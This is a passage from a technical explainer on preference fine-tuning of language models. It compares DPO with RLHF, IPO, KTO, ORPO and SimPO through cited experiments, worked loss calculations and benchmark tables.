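| Reddit posts, sampling temperature 0 (the best for PPO) | 61 | 57 |
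| News articles, temperature 0 | 36 | 26 |
| News articles, temperature 0.25 | 31 | 23 |

Neither model had trained on news articles, so the lower rows are a small test of generalisation. When people compared the Reddit summaries, they preferred DPO's to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. They agreed with GPT-4 on 67 per cent of these comparisons and with each other on 65 per cent, which suggests that GPT-4 was about as reliable a judge as another person.

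The dialogue experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations with human preference labels. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the answers people had preferred in the test set. It matched or beat sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The comparison with PPO was weaker here, because Rafailov and colleagues could not get a public PPO model to outperform the untuned 2.8-billion-parameter model and used the best of 128 answers as a rough substitute.

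These results showed that DPO could compete despite being simpler, but not how it would perform with larger models or against better-tuned baselines. Developers have since applied it to much larger models. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO after SFT on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, with a separate preference dataset for each.

### Where the pairs come from

Human labels are the original source of preference data, but they are expensive and annotators disagree. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) warns that treating all annotators as alike pulls the model towards the majority's preferences.

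Many developers therefore use a model as the judge. For Tülu 3, several strong models answered 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and a lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the scoring cost about $10,000. A developer can also keep only clear cases. In the 2026 work on introspection, the fine-tuned model wrote five reports for each prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair only if the best scored at least 4 and the worst at most 3.

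A third source of preference pairs needs no judge, because it takes a strong model's answer as the chosen one and a weak model's answer as the rejected one, assuming the strong model is usually better. Geng and colleagues found that this works even when the model being trained is better than both. They attribute this to the difference between the two answers, which gives the policy a direction of improvement that it can follow beyond the quality of the chosen answer.

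Their simplest experiment counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 per answer before training.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT pulled the model towards three headings, whereas DPO trained it to favour more headings. This is also a danger, since the model ended up turning almost every word into a heading.

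The same contrast appeared with ordinary answers from models weaker than the one being trained. SFT on the chosen answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. Geng and colleagues then replaced Tülu 3's preference data with pairs that each contained one answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and one from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks. This is perhaps the best evidence that preference pairs can teach a model something it cannot learn by imitating the better answers.

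*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, applies the idea to reasoning. Further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B made the model worse. The developers then paired traces from Qwen3 32B with traces from the smaller Qwen3 0.6B and trained the model on 200,000 pairs. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results after each stage, ending with reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
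|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

DPO produced most of the gain in programming and on AIME 2025, but instruction following improved only with reinforcement learning. The developers had to limit the amount of preference data because training for too long made the model worse.

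*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) traces a weakness of strong-and-weak pairs to style. If the same model always writes the chosen answer, its habits predict the label. Suppose the strong model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its answers and the weak one in 30 per cent. Picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, would identify the chosen answer 75 per cent of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't remove this clue.

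Curci and colleagues rewrote the answers in an existing preference dataset with several pairs of strong and weak models, then trained a one-billion-parameter model on each version. Training on the original data, in which many models wrote the answers and a model judged them, raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on the strong-and-weak versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average, even though the trained models learned to tell chosen answers from rejected ones more accurately. In a further test on four other models, drawing the answers from nine models without a judge recovered part of the gain for three of them. The researchers did not remove the stylistic clues directly, so the evidence that style caused the failure is indirect.

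Their results are hard to reconcile with those of *Olmo 3*, since one of their pairs was also Qwen3 32B and 0.6B. But they switched off the models' long reasoning. Perhaps the difference in quality between two reasoning traces is large enough to outweigh the difference in style. For their model without long reasoning, the Olmo developers combined strong-and-weak pairs with judged pairs and found that each helped.

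### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if several conditions hold, but finite training runs of the two methods may still produce different models.

DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) explains that if they don't, the inferred rewards can be biased, which can bias the policy too. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model requires a choice between every pair of answers, even though people may find some pairs impossible to compare. It extends the theory to let people abstain. Standard reward models also rely on Bradley-Terry, so a violation of this assumption would affect both methods.

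DPO also depends on which responses the data covers. The loss evaluates only the responses in the dataset, but training can also change the probability of all the others, which have no preference labels. Kallus shows that coverage is not a problem if both responses in every pair are independent samples from the reference model, as in the procedure above. Pairs written by other models, like those for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, do not have that guarantee. RLHF also learns its reward from a limited set of pairs, but it then samples new responses, an advantage discussed in the section on keeping a reward model.

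Finally, the policy must be able to represent the optimum. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) note in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the derivation treats the policy as a table in which every response can have any probability. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are responses, so changing one probability changes others. If no setting of the weights reproduces the true reward, DPO finds the closest implicit reward that the network can express. Closeness here depends on how often each comparison occurs in the data, which has no bearing on which answer is best.

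Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also requires a good enough reference model. Without one, the DPO loss can fall while the worse response remains far more likely. In the example of the long and the short response, the reference model gave the rejected response a log-probability 80 higher than the chosen one. With a true reward gap of 2 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy narrows that difference by 20 and still gives the rejected response a log-probability 60 higher. But the algebra above does not assume a good reference model, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal RLHF policy also makes the rejected response more likely. Their example is better evidence of a limit that the two methods share, since a KL penalty can keep the policy close to a bad reference model.

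## The case for other preference losses: IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO

DPO removed the reward model from RLHF but kept the Bradley-Terry model, the preference pairs, the reference model and the preceding SFT stage. Researchers soon proposed losses that drop one or more of these. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) avoids the Bradley-Terry model, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT stage, while simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model but keeps the SFT stage.

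The worked pair from the previous section shows how the losses differ. It now needs lengths, because ORPO and SimPO average over tokens.

| Response | Tokens | Reference log-probability | Policy log-probability | Change | Policy average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 4 | −8 | −6 | +2 | −1.5 |
| Rejected | 10 | −9 | −10 | −1 | −1.0 |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO gives this pair a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554.

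### IPO: a finite target for the margin

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object to how DPO handles near-certain preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 100 per cent corresponds to an infinite reward gap. If one response wins every comparison in the data, DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap, so the optimal policy never produces the losing response, whatever the value of $\beta$.

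Such certainty is common in preference data, even when people disagree. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so the observed preference is always 100 per cent. If 80 per cent of people prefer an answer, three annotators will still all choose it 51 per cent of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards from becoming as extreme as the data imply. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

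To derive a different loss, they start from a more general objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, and $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in RLHF. The function $\Psi$ converts a preference probability into a reward. If Bradley-Terry holds, choosing $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. This function is steep near 0 and 1, so raising a preference from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds as much reward as raising it from 50 to 91 per cent. IPO uses the identity function, $\Psi(q) = q$, so a response's reward is its chance of beating a response from $\mu$, which cannot exceed 1.

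The rest follows DPO's derivation. With $\Delta(y)$ again standing for the change in a response's log-probability from the reference model, the optimum satisfies:

$$\Delta(y) - \Delta(y') = \frac{P(y \succ \mu) - P(y' \succ \mu)}{\tau}$$

The probabilities on the right are unknown, so IPO replaces them with the labels. Each pair supplies two targets. Read with the chosen response first, its label is 1 and the target for the difference is $1/\tau$. Read the other way round, its label is 0 and the target is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives, apart from a constant:

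$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the replacement is correct on average if both responses are independent samples from $\mu$.

With $\tau$ at 0.1, the two targets are 10 and 0, and the combined target is 5. The worked pair has a difference of 2 − (−1) = 3, so its loss is (3 − 5)² = 4, and the next step increases the difference. At a difference of 7 the loss would also be 4, but training would then reduce the difference, whereas DPO would keep increasing it. The published loss also multiplies the square by $\tau$, which gives 0.4 for this pair. Later descriptions, such as the one in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), omit this factor, which changes only the size of each step.

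Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and people always prefer the first. The table shows the optimal probability of the first response.

| $\tau$ (or $\beta$) | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.512 | 1 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this pattern in small simulations. With three possible responses and one comparison of each pair, DPO learned to always produce the winner at every strength of regularisation they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when regularisation was strong. The simulations didn't involve a language model, so they illustrate the argument but don't show how much the problem matters in practice.

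IPO has its own weakness because it sets the same target for every pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a pair can reach zero loss while still in the wrong order if the reference model gives the rejected response a high enough probability relative to the chosen one. In the previous section's example of a long and a short response, the reference model gave the rejected response a log-probability 80 higher. With a target of 5, IPO would stop with the rejected response still 75 ahead. Reversing the order would take a target above 80, and so a $\tau$ below 0.00625, which would leave every other pair almost unrestrained.

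*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss, like DPO's, restricts only the difference between the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses. The chosen response can therefore become less likely even when IPO's loss is zero.

### KTO: good or bad labels instead of pairs

A thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it with another answer to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, wanted to learn from such feedback because it is cheaper and more plentiful than preference pairs. Their earlier test of a simplified offline version of PPO suggested that it might be enough. This version gave every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. It matched DPO on six of seven models, falling behind only on the largest, but it was sensitive to its settings.

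KTO takes its form from prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people choose between gambles. People judge an outcome $z$ as a gain or loss from a reference point $z_0$. Each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size:

$$v(z) = \begin{cases}(z - z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0 - z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0\end{cases}$$

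The two numbers are medians from experiments with people. A gain of $100 has a value of 57.5 and a loss of $100 has a value of −129.5.

In KTO, the outcome is the change in a response's log-probability, $\Delta(y)$. Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the powers, which make training numerically unstable, with the sigmoid function. They also replace the single factor of 2.25 with separate weights for good and bad responses, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$:

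$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta(y) - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \Delta(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

The worked pair becomes two separate examples, with the chosen response labelled good and the rejected one labelled bad. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, the reference point 0.5 and both weights 1. The good response is 1.5 above the reference point, so its loss is 1 − σ(0.15) = 0.463. The bad response is 1.5 below it and has the same loss. With a reference point of 0, the loss would be 0.450 for the good response and 0.475 for the bad one.

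The reference point is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average $\Delta$ over responses sampled from the policy. If the policy makes a good response more likely by making everything in a similar style more likely, the reference point rises too and the loss hardly improves, so the policy has to learn what sets the good response apart.

KTO estimates this average without sampling from the policy, which would be slow. It pairs each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt, averages $\Delta$ over these mismatched pairs, and sets the average to zero if it is negative. Values of 0.9, −0.2 and 0.8 would give the reference point of 0.5 used above. The estimate is biased, but it needs only one extra forward pass. KTO treats it as a constant when computing the gradient.

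The sigmoid also changes which examples get the most weight. DPO's weight on a pair rises towards 1 as the margin becomes more negative, whereas KTO's weight on an example is highest at the reference point and falls in both directions. The first column below gives DPO's margin, or KTO's scaled distance from the reference point on the correct side.

| Margin or distance | Weight in DPO | Weight in KTO |
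|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| +2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| +5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Under KTO, a response labelled good therefore has almost no effect on training once its implied reward is very low. This helps if the label is wrong, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that it can make KTO underfit if the label is right and the example is merely hard. They expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent preferences and KTO on noisy ones.

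The KTO paper also includes a theorem about contradictory labels. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the reference model makes B more than 58 times as likely as A, DPO's optimal policy still favours B, whereas a KTO update with equal weights moves towards A. This is weaker support for KTO than it seems, because the theorem compares DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's first update. DPO also moves towards A, multiplying the ratio of A's probability to B's by 58.

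#### The evidence for KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on three public preference datasets, and used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with the answers that SFT would have used as targets. After SFT, KTO matched DPO across this range. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. DPO without SFT produced rambling answers and invented whole conversations. KTO without SFT kept answers about the same length as before, and on the two largest Llama models it did about as well as KTO with SFT.

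These datasets consisted of pairs, so KTO might have benefited from seeing two answers to the same prompt. The KTO paper tested this by discarding up to 90 per cent of the good responses at random and keeping all the bad ones. The 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO on the remaining data still outperformed the one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

KTO can handle unequal numbers of good and bad examples by weighting the two classes differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With one good response for every ten bad ones, they set the weight of each bad response, $\lambda_U$, to 1 and that of each good response, $\lambda_D$, to 13.33, which gave the good responses 1.33 times the total weight of the bad ones. For a task such as preventing toxic answers, they suggest giving the bad examples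 more total weight.

In a second test, Mistral 7B was trained with KTO on only one response per prompt, which removed 72 per cent of the data. Its win rate was 63.1 per cent, compared with 65.2 per cent for KTO on all the responses and 60.0 per cent for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of almost four points, so the test shows that KTO can work without paired responses, but not that it beats DPO.

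Their ablations, which remove or change one component at a time, indicate which parts of the loss matter. All the models below started from the same SFT model and trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Training | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 |
| DPO | 40.0 |
| KTO | 53.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 |
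| KTO without the reference model | 47.5 |
| KTO with a logarithmic value function, as in DPO | 42.5 |

Most of KTO's gain disappears when the value function no longer flattens out for badly misjudged examples. That fits the explanation that KTO benefits from ignoring noisy labels. The result provides little evidence about prospect theory itself, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly don't judge text by the same function they use for monetary gambles.

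### ORPO: one stage for SFT and preferences

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, reject splitting training into an SFT stage and a preference stage. Their argument starts with an experiment in which they fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, on only the chosen responses in Anthropic's preference dataset and tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Both rose together, and the rejected responses sometimes became more likely than the chosen ones.

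The likely reason is that both responses in a pair are assistant replies to the same user, often with the same words and format. SFT makes all text of this kind more likely, so a later DPO stage has to undo part of what SFT taught.

ORPO adds a penalty for the rejected response to the SFT loss. It first computes an average probability per token, $\bar{P}(y)$, by taking the exponential of the average log-probability. It then converts this into odds:

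$$\mathrm{odds}(y) = \frac{\bar{P}(y)}{1 - \bar{P}(y)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \bar{P}(y_w) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right)$$

The first term of ORPO's loss is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response. The second has the same form as DPO's loss, with log-odds in place of implicit rewards. Neither term uses a reference model.

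For the worked pair, the calculation runs as follows:

| Response | Average log-probability | $\bar{P}$ | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −1.5 | 0.223 | 0.287 | −1.248 |
| Rejected | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.582 | −0.541 |

The difference in log-odds is −0.706, so the odds-ratio term is −log σ(−0.706) = 1.107. The SFT term is 1.5, so with $\lambda$ at 0.1, the total loss is 1.5 + 0.1 × 1.107 = 1.611.

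The gradient shows that the penalty is weak. On this pair, ORPO pushes the chosen response's average log-probability up with a strength of 1.086, of which 1 comes from the SFT term, and pushes the rejected response's average down with a strength of 0.106. Hong and colleagues argue that this is enough, because SFT accounts for most of the learning and needs only a signal about which style to avoid. The penalty fades as the chosen response pulls ahead, just as DPO's weight does.

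Hong and colleagues used ORPO to train three base models on UltraFeedback alone, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25. On AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compared the answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached a win rate of 81.3 per cent. Meta's own 13-billion-parameter chat version, trained with RLHF, reached 81.1 per cent. ORPO can therefore turn a base model into a usable assistant in one stage. The results are less informative about DPO, because when they trained Llama 2 with SFT and then DPO on the same data, they could not evaluate its answers.

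There is also evidence against dropping the SFT stage. In the SimPO paper's experiments, ORPO gave better results when it started from an SFT model than from a base model. A preference dataset may be too small or too narrow to replace a full set of SFT examples.

### SimPO: no reference model, average log-probabilities

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, object to DPO's implicit reward for two reasons. It requires a reference model, which uses memory and computation, and it compares the policy with that model even though the policy generates text without it.

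The simplest alternative is to use the response's log-probability as the reward. But log-probabilities fall with length, as the background section explained. If the chosen response is the longer one, the policy has to inflate the probabilities of its tokens to give it the higher total. SimPO therefore divides by the number of tokens, $|y|$. It also subtracts a margin $\gamma$, so that the chosen response has to lead by more than a little:

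$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1, the chosen response in the worked pair has a reward of 2 × (−1.5) = −3 and the rejected response has 2 × (−1.0) = −2. The difference is −1, and subtracting the margin $\gamma$ gives −2, so the loss is −log σ(−2) = 2.127. At these settings the sigmoid reaches 0.5 only when the chosen response's average log-probability is 0.5 higher than the rejected response's, so that its typical token is 1.65 times as likely. A wider lead still lowers the loss, whereas IPO penalises a lead beyond its target.

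Dividing by length also gives the shorter response more weight. The rejected response is 2.5 times as long as the chosen one, so a change of 1 in the chosen response's total log-probability matters 2.5 times as much as the same change in the rejected response's. DPO weights the two changes equally.

#### Which response does the model prefer?

DPO's implicit reward orders the worked pair correctly, with a margin of +0.3, so DPO gives the pair less than half of the maximum weight. SimPO's reward orders it incorrectly, so SimPO gives it a large weight. Meng and colleagues found that this disagreement is common. After DPO training on UltraFeedback, almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly had a lower average log-probability for the chosen response than for the rejected one.

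They take this as a sign that DPO optimises the wrong quantity, since the average log-probability is close to what guides generation. The argument is strongest for beam search, which often ranks candidates by that average. It is weaker for ordinary sampling, where the chance of producing a response depends on its total log-probability. In the worked pair, the totals are −6 and −10, so the policy is about 55 times as likely to write the chosen response as the rejected one, partly because the chosen response is shorter. Yet the pair counts as misordered under SimPO's measure. Neither the total nor the average is a neutral measure of the model's preference when lengths differ, so the case for SimPO has to rest on its empirical results.

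#### What each part contributes

Meng and colleagues tested both changes by removing them one at a time, using two versions of Mistral 7B. The "base" version had gone through SFT on public data, and the "instruct" version was the developer's own chat model, trained on preference pairs made from its own answers. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, statistically corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers.

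| Loss | Base (%) | Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |

Length normalisation is essential to SimPO. Without it, the model wrote long, repetitive answers and scored below DPO in both settings. The rank correlation between the average log-probability of its answers and their length was 0.82, compared with 0.34 for full SimPO and 0.59 for DPO. DPO's reference model partially corrects for length.

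How much the margin helps depends on the setting. It accounts for 4.7 of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO in the first column, but for only 1.2 of 5.3 points in the second. As Meng and colleagues raised the margin, SimPO ordered more of the held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate rose at first and then fell. They recommend a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5 and a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5. This $\beta$ is much larger than DPO's usual 0.1 because it multiplies an average over tokens instead of a total.

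SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues report that the policy stayed fairly close anyway. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models, but concede that the policy could degenerate in principle.

### What each method needs

Raheja and Pochhi sort preference methods by how they model preferences, how they limit drift and whether they use online or offline data. In their standard form, DPO and the four losses here learn from offline data. The table compares their practical requirements.

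| Method | Data | Reference model | Separate SFT stage | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | Yes | Yes | $\beta$ |
| IPO | Preference pairs | Yes | Yes | $\tau$ |
| KTO | Responses labelled good or bad | Yes | Optional for strong base models | $\beta$, $\lambda_D$, $\lambda_U$ |
| ORPO | Preference pairs | No | Optional | $\lambda$ |
| SimPO | Preference pairs | No | Yes | $\beta$, $\gamma$ |

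Every method also needs a suitable learning rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO's best rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, so a developer who switches losses but keeps the old rate may misjudge the new loss. The choice among these methods often depends mainly on the available data. If a company has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, KTO is the natural choice.

### What the unifying theories show

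Several researchers have looked for a structure common to these losses. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) reduces each loss to a standard form and finds that ORPO and SimPO share one, while DPO and IPO each have their own. KTO doesn't reduce to a pairwise form. The match between ORPO and SimPO makes sense because odds rise whenever the average log-probability does, so both losses always rank two responses in the same order. They still differ in practice because ORPO also contains an SFT term and SimPO a margin.

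*Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) repeats DPO's derivation with an arbitrary prior distribution in place of the reference model. Each choice of prior gives a different loss. To obtain SimPO, the prior must include the policy's own probability raised to the power $1 - 1/|y|$. For the chosen response in the worked pair, the logarithm of this factor is −6 × 0.75 = −4.5. Subtracting it from the policy's log-probability of −6 leaves −1.5, the average per token. But the derivation assumes that the prior stays fixed while the policy is optimised, and this prior changes with the policy. The result is therefore useful for comparing the formulas, but it doesn't give SimPO the same guarantee as DPO.

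In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou and colleagues use the theory of human choice to prove that any loss that falls steadily as the margin grows is compatible with any model of choice in a broad class that includes Bradley-Terry. A developer therefore doesn't need a new theory of preferences to justify a new loss. Their framework covers SimPO's margin and gives a reason for averaging over length, since the average log-probability corresponds to the single probability closest, in KL divergence, to those of all the tokens. It excludes IPO's squared loss, which rises again once the margin passes the target. IPO's designers intended that rise, so the exclusion reflects a limit of the framework as much as a fault in IPO.

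The most practical of these theories is generalised preference optimisation, from Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024). It writes a whole family of losses as a convex function $f$ of DPO's margin $m$. DPO uses $-\log\sigma(m)$, IPO uses $(m-1)^2$ up to scaling, and an earlier method called SLiC uses $\max(0, 1-m)$. Near the start of training, when $m$ is small, one can approximate the first two by simple polynomials:

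$$\text{DPO: } 0.693 - 0.5\,m + 0.125\,m^2 \qquad\qquad \text{IPO: } 1 - 2m + m^2$$

For the worked pair, DPO's polynomial gives 0.554 at $m = 0.3$, which matches the exact loss to three decimals. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the linear term in $m$ acts like a reward signal for separating the two responses, while the squared term substitutes for the KL penalty by penalising the policy for moving away from the reference model. IPO's squared term is twice as large as DPO's relative to the linear term, so IPO restrains the policy sooner.

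This regularisation applies only to the responses in the dataset, whereas RLHF's KL penalty applies to the responses the policy generates. Tang and colleagues found that the different loss functions achieved similar trade-offs between regularisation and performance, although the best settings varied.

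## The case for keeping a reward model and sampling new answers

*Ultra-DPO* (2026) points out that DPO and RLHF differ in where their labels and responses come from. DPO uses human labels on a fixed set of responses, while RLHF uses a reward model's estimates on responses the policy has just written. Defenders of RLHF argue that both differences count in its favour, because new samples show where the policy is drifting and a reward model can learn more from the same preferences than a policy can.

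### A low loss with the wrong answer

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a simple example of how DPO can go wrong. A prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes C. The dataset contains a single pair, in which A is preferred to B. If the policy gives A and B the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is:

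$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The probability of C does not appear in the formula. The table shows the loss for three policies with $\beta$ at 0.1.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Almost always writes A | 1.0 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 0.095 |
| Mostly writes C | 0.1 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.9 | 0.095 |

The last two policies have the same loss because A is ten billion times as likely as B in both. In the original example, both B's probability and the loss fall to exactly zero. Training with DPO therefore does not favour the policy that writes A over the one that writes C nine times out of ten, although nobody has judged C.

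RLHF cannot reach the last policy, because its optimum only rescales the reference model's probabilities, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Real models give every response some probability, which weakens this protection. If the reference model gave C a probability of 0.001 and the reward model scored C 0.84 points above A, RLHF would end up with the same 0.9 for C. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that reward models can overrate unfamiliar text in this way. They prove that every policy PPO can reach by optimising a reward model that fits the data also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be reached this way. DPO can therefore fail in the same ways as RLHF, and in others.

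*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) offers an offline remedy that combines the DPO loss with an SFT loss on the chosen response. In the example, the SFT term would be 2.303 for the policy that mostly writes C and almost zero for the one that writes A, which breaks the tie.

### What the data has to cover

The example shows why DPO depends so heavily on coverage. A dataset covers a policy if the responses the policy is likely to produce also had a reasonable chance of appearing in the data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO is guaranteed to approach the best policy only if the data covers every policy that training might produce. For RLHF, it is enough for the data to cover the policies near the reference model.

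Their proof shows that a small error can make DPO fail. If the implicit rewards of A and B are each 0.01 too low and $\beta$ is 0.1, both probabilities are multiplied by $e^{-0.1} = 0.905$, and the remaining 9.5 per cent of the probability goes to C. If both rewards were 0.23 too low, 90 per cent would go to C. The DPO loss doesn't change in either case, because the difference between the two rewards stays the same.

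RLHF limits this drift in two ways. It computes the KL penalty on responses the policy has just written, so moving probability to C immediately raises the penalty. Developers also usually clip or normalise the reward model's output. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, moving away from the reference model can raise the average reward by at most 2, so the optimal policy's penalty is at most 2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 20. That still allows large changes in individual probabilities, so the limit is useful only if the data has good coverage of the responses that policies within it would produce.

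To test the explanation, Song and colleagues developed HyPO, which keeps DPO's offline pairs but adds a KL penalty on new, unlabelled samples from the policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and reduced its KL divergence from 69 to 49. PPO still had a higher win rate in earlier work with a similar set-up, so drift seems to explain only part of DPO's disadvantage.

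DPO can fail even with broad coverage. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with global coverage and unlimited preference data in which DPO lowers the true expected reward, because its result depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised the expected reward.

### Why a reward may be easier to learn than a policy

RLHF usually does better than DPO in practice, even though a reward model trained on human preferences cannot contain more information about them than the preferences themselves, and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods reach the same solution under idealised conditions, including perfect optimisation and a reward model that can express exactly the same reward functions as the policy.

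One experiment compared offline and online DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models and the same starting model, human preferences and optimiser for both. The offline version ran DPO on the human-labelled pairs. The online version trained a reward model on those pairs, sampled 25 new summaries per prompt, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when both versions were trained on smaller fractions of the data.

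Swamy and colleagues explain this by a gap between generation and verification: for many tasks, checking an answer is simpler than producing one. For example, checking a route through a maze only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding the route requires knowing the right direction at every junction. A network can learn the simpler function, checking, from fewer examples, even if it has enough capacity for both. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that does well under this simple reward, so it doesn't have to search among all the policies that fit the preference data.

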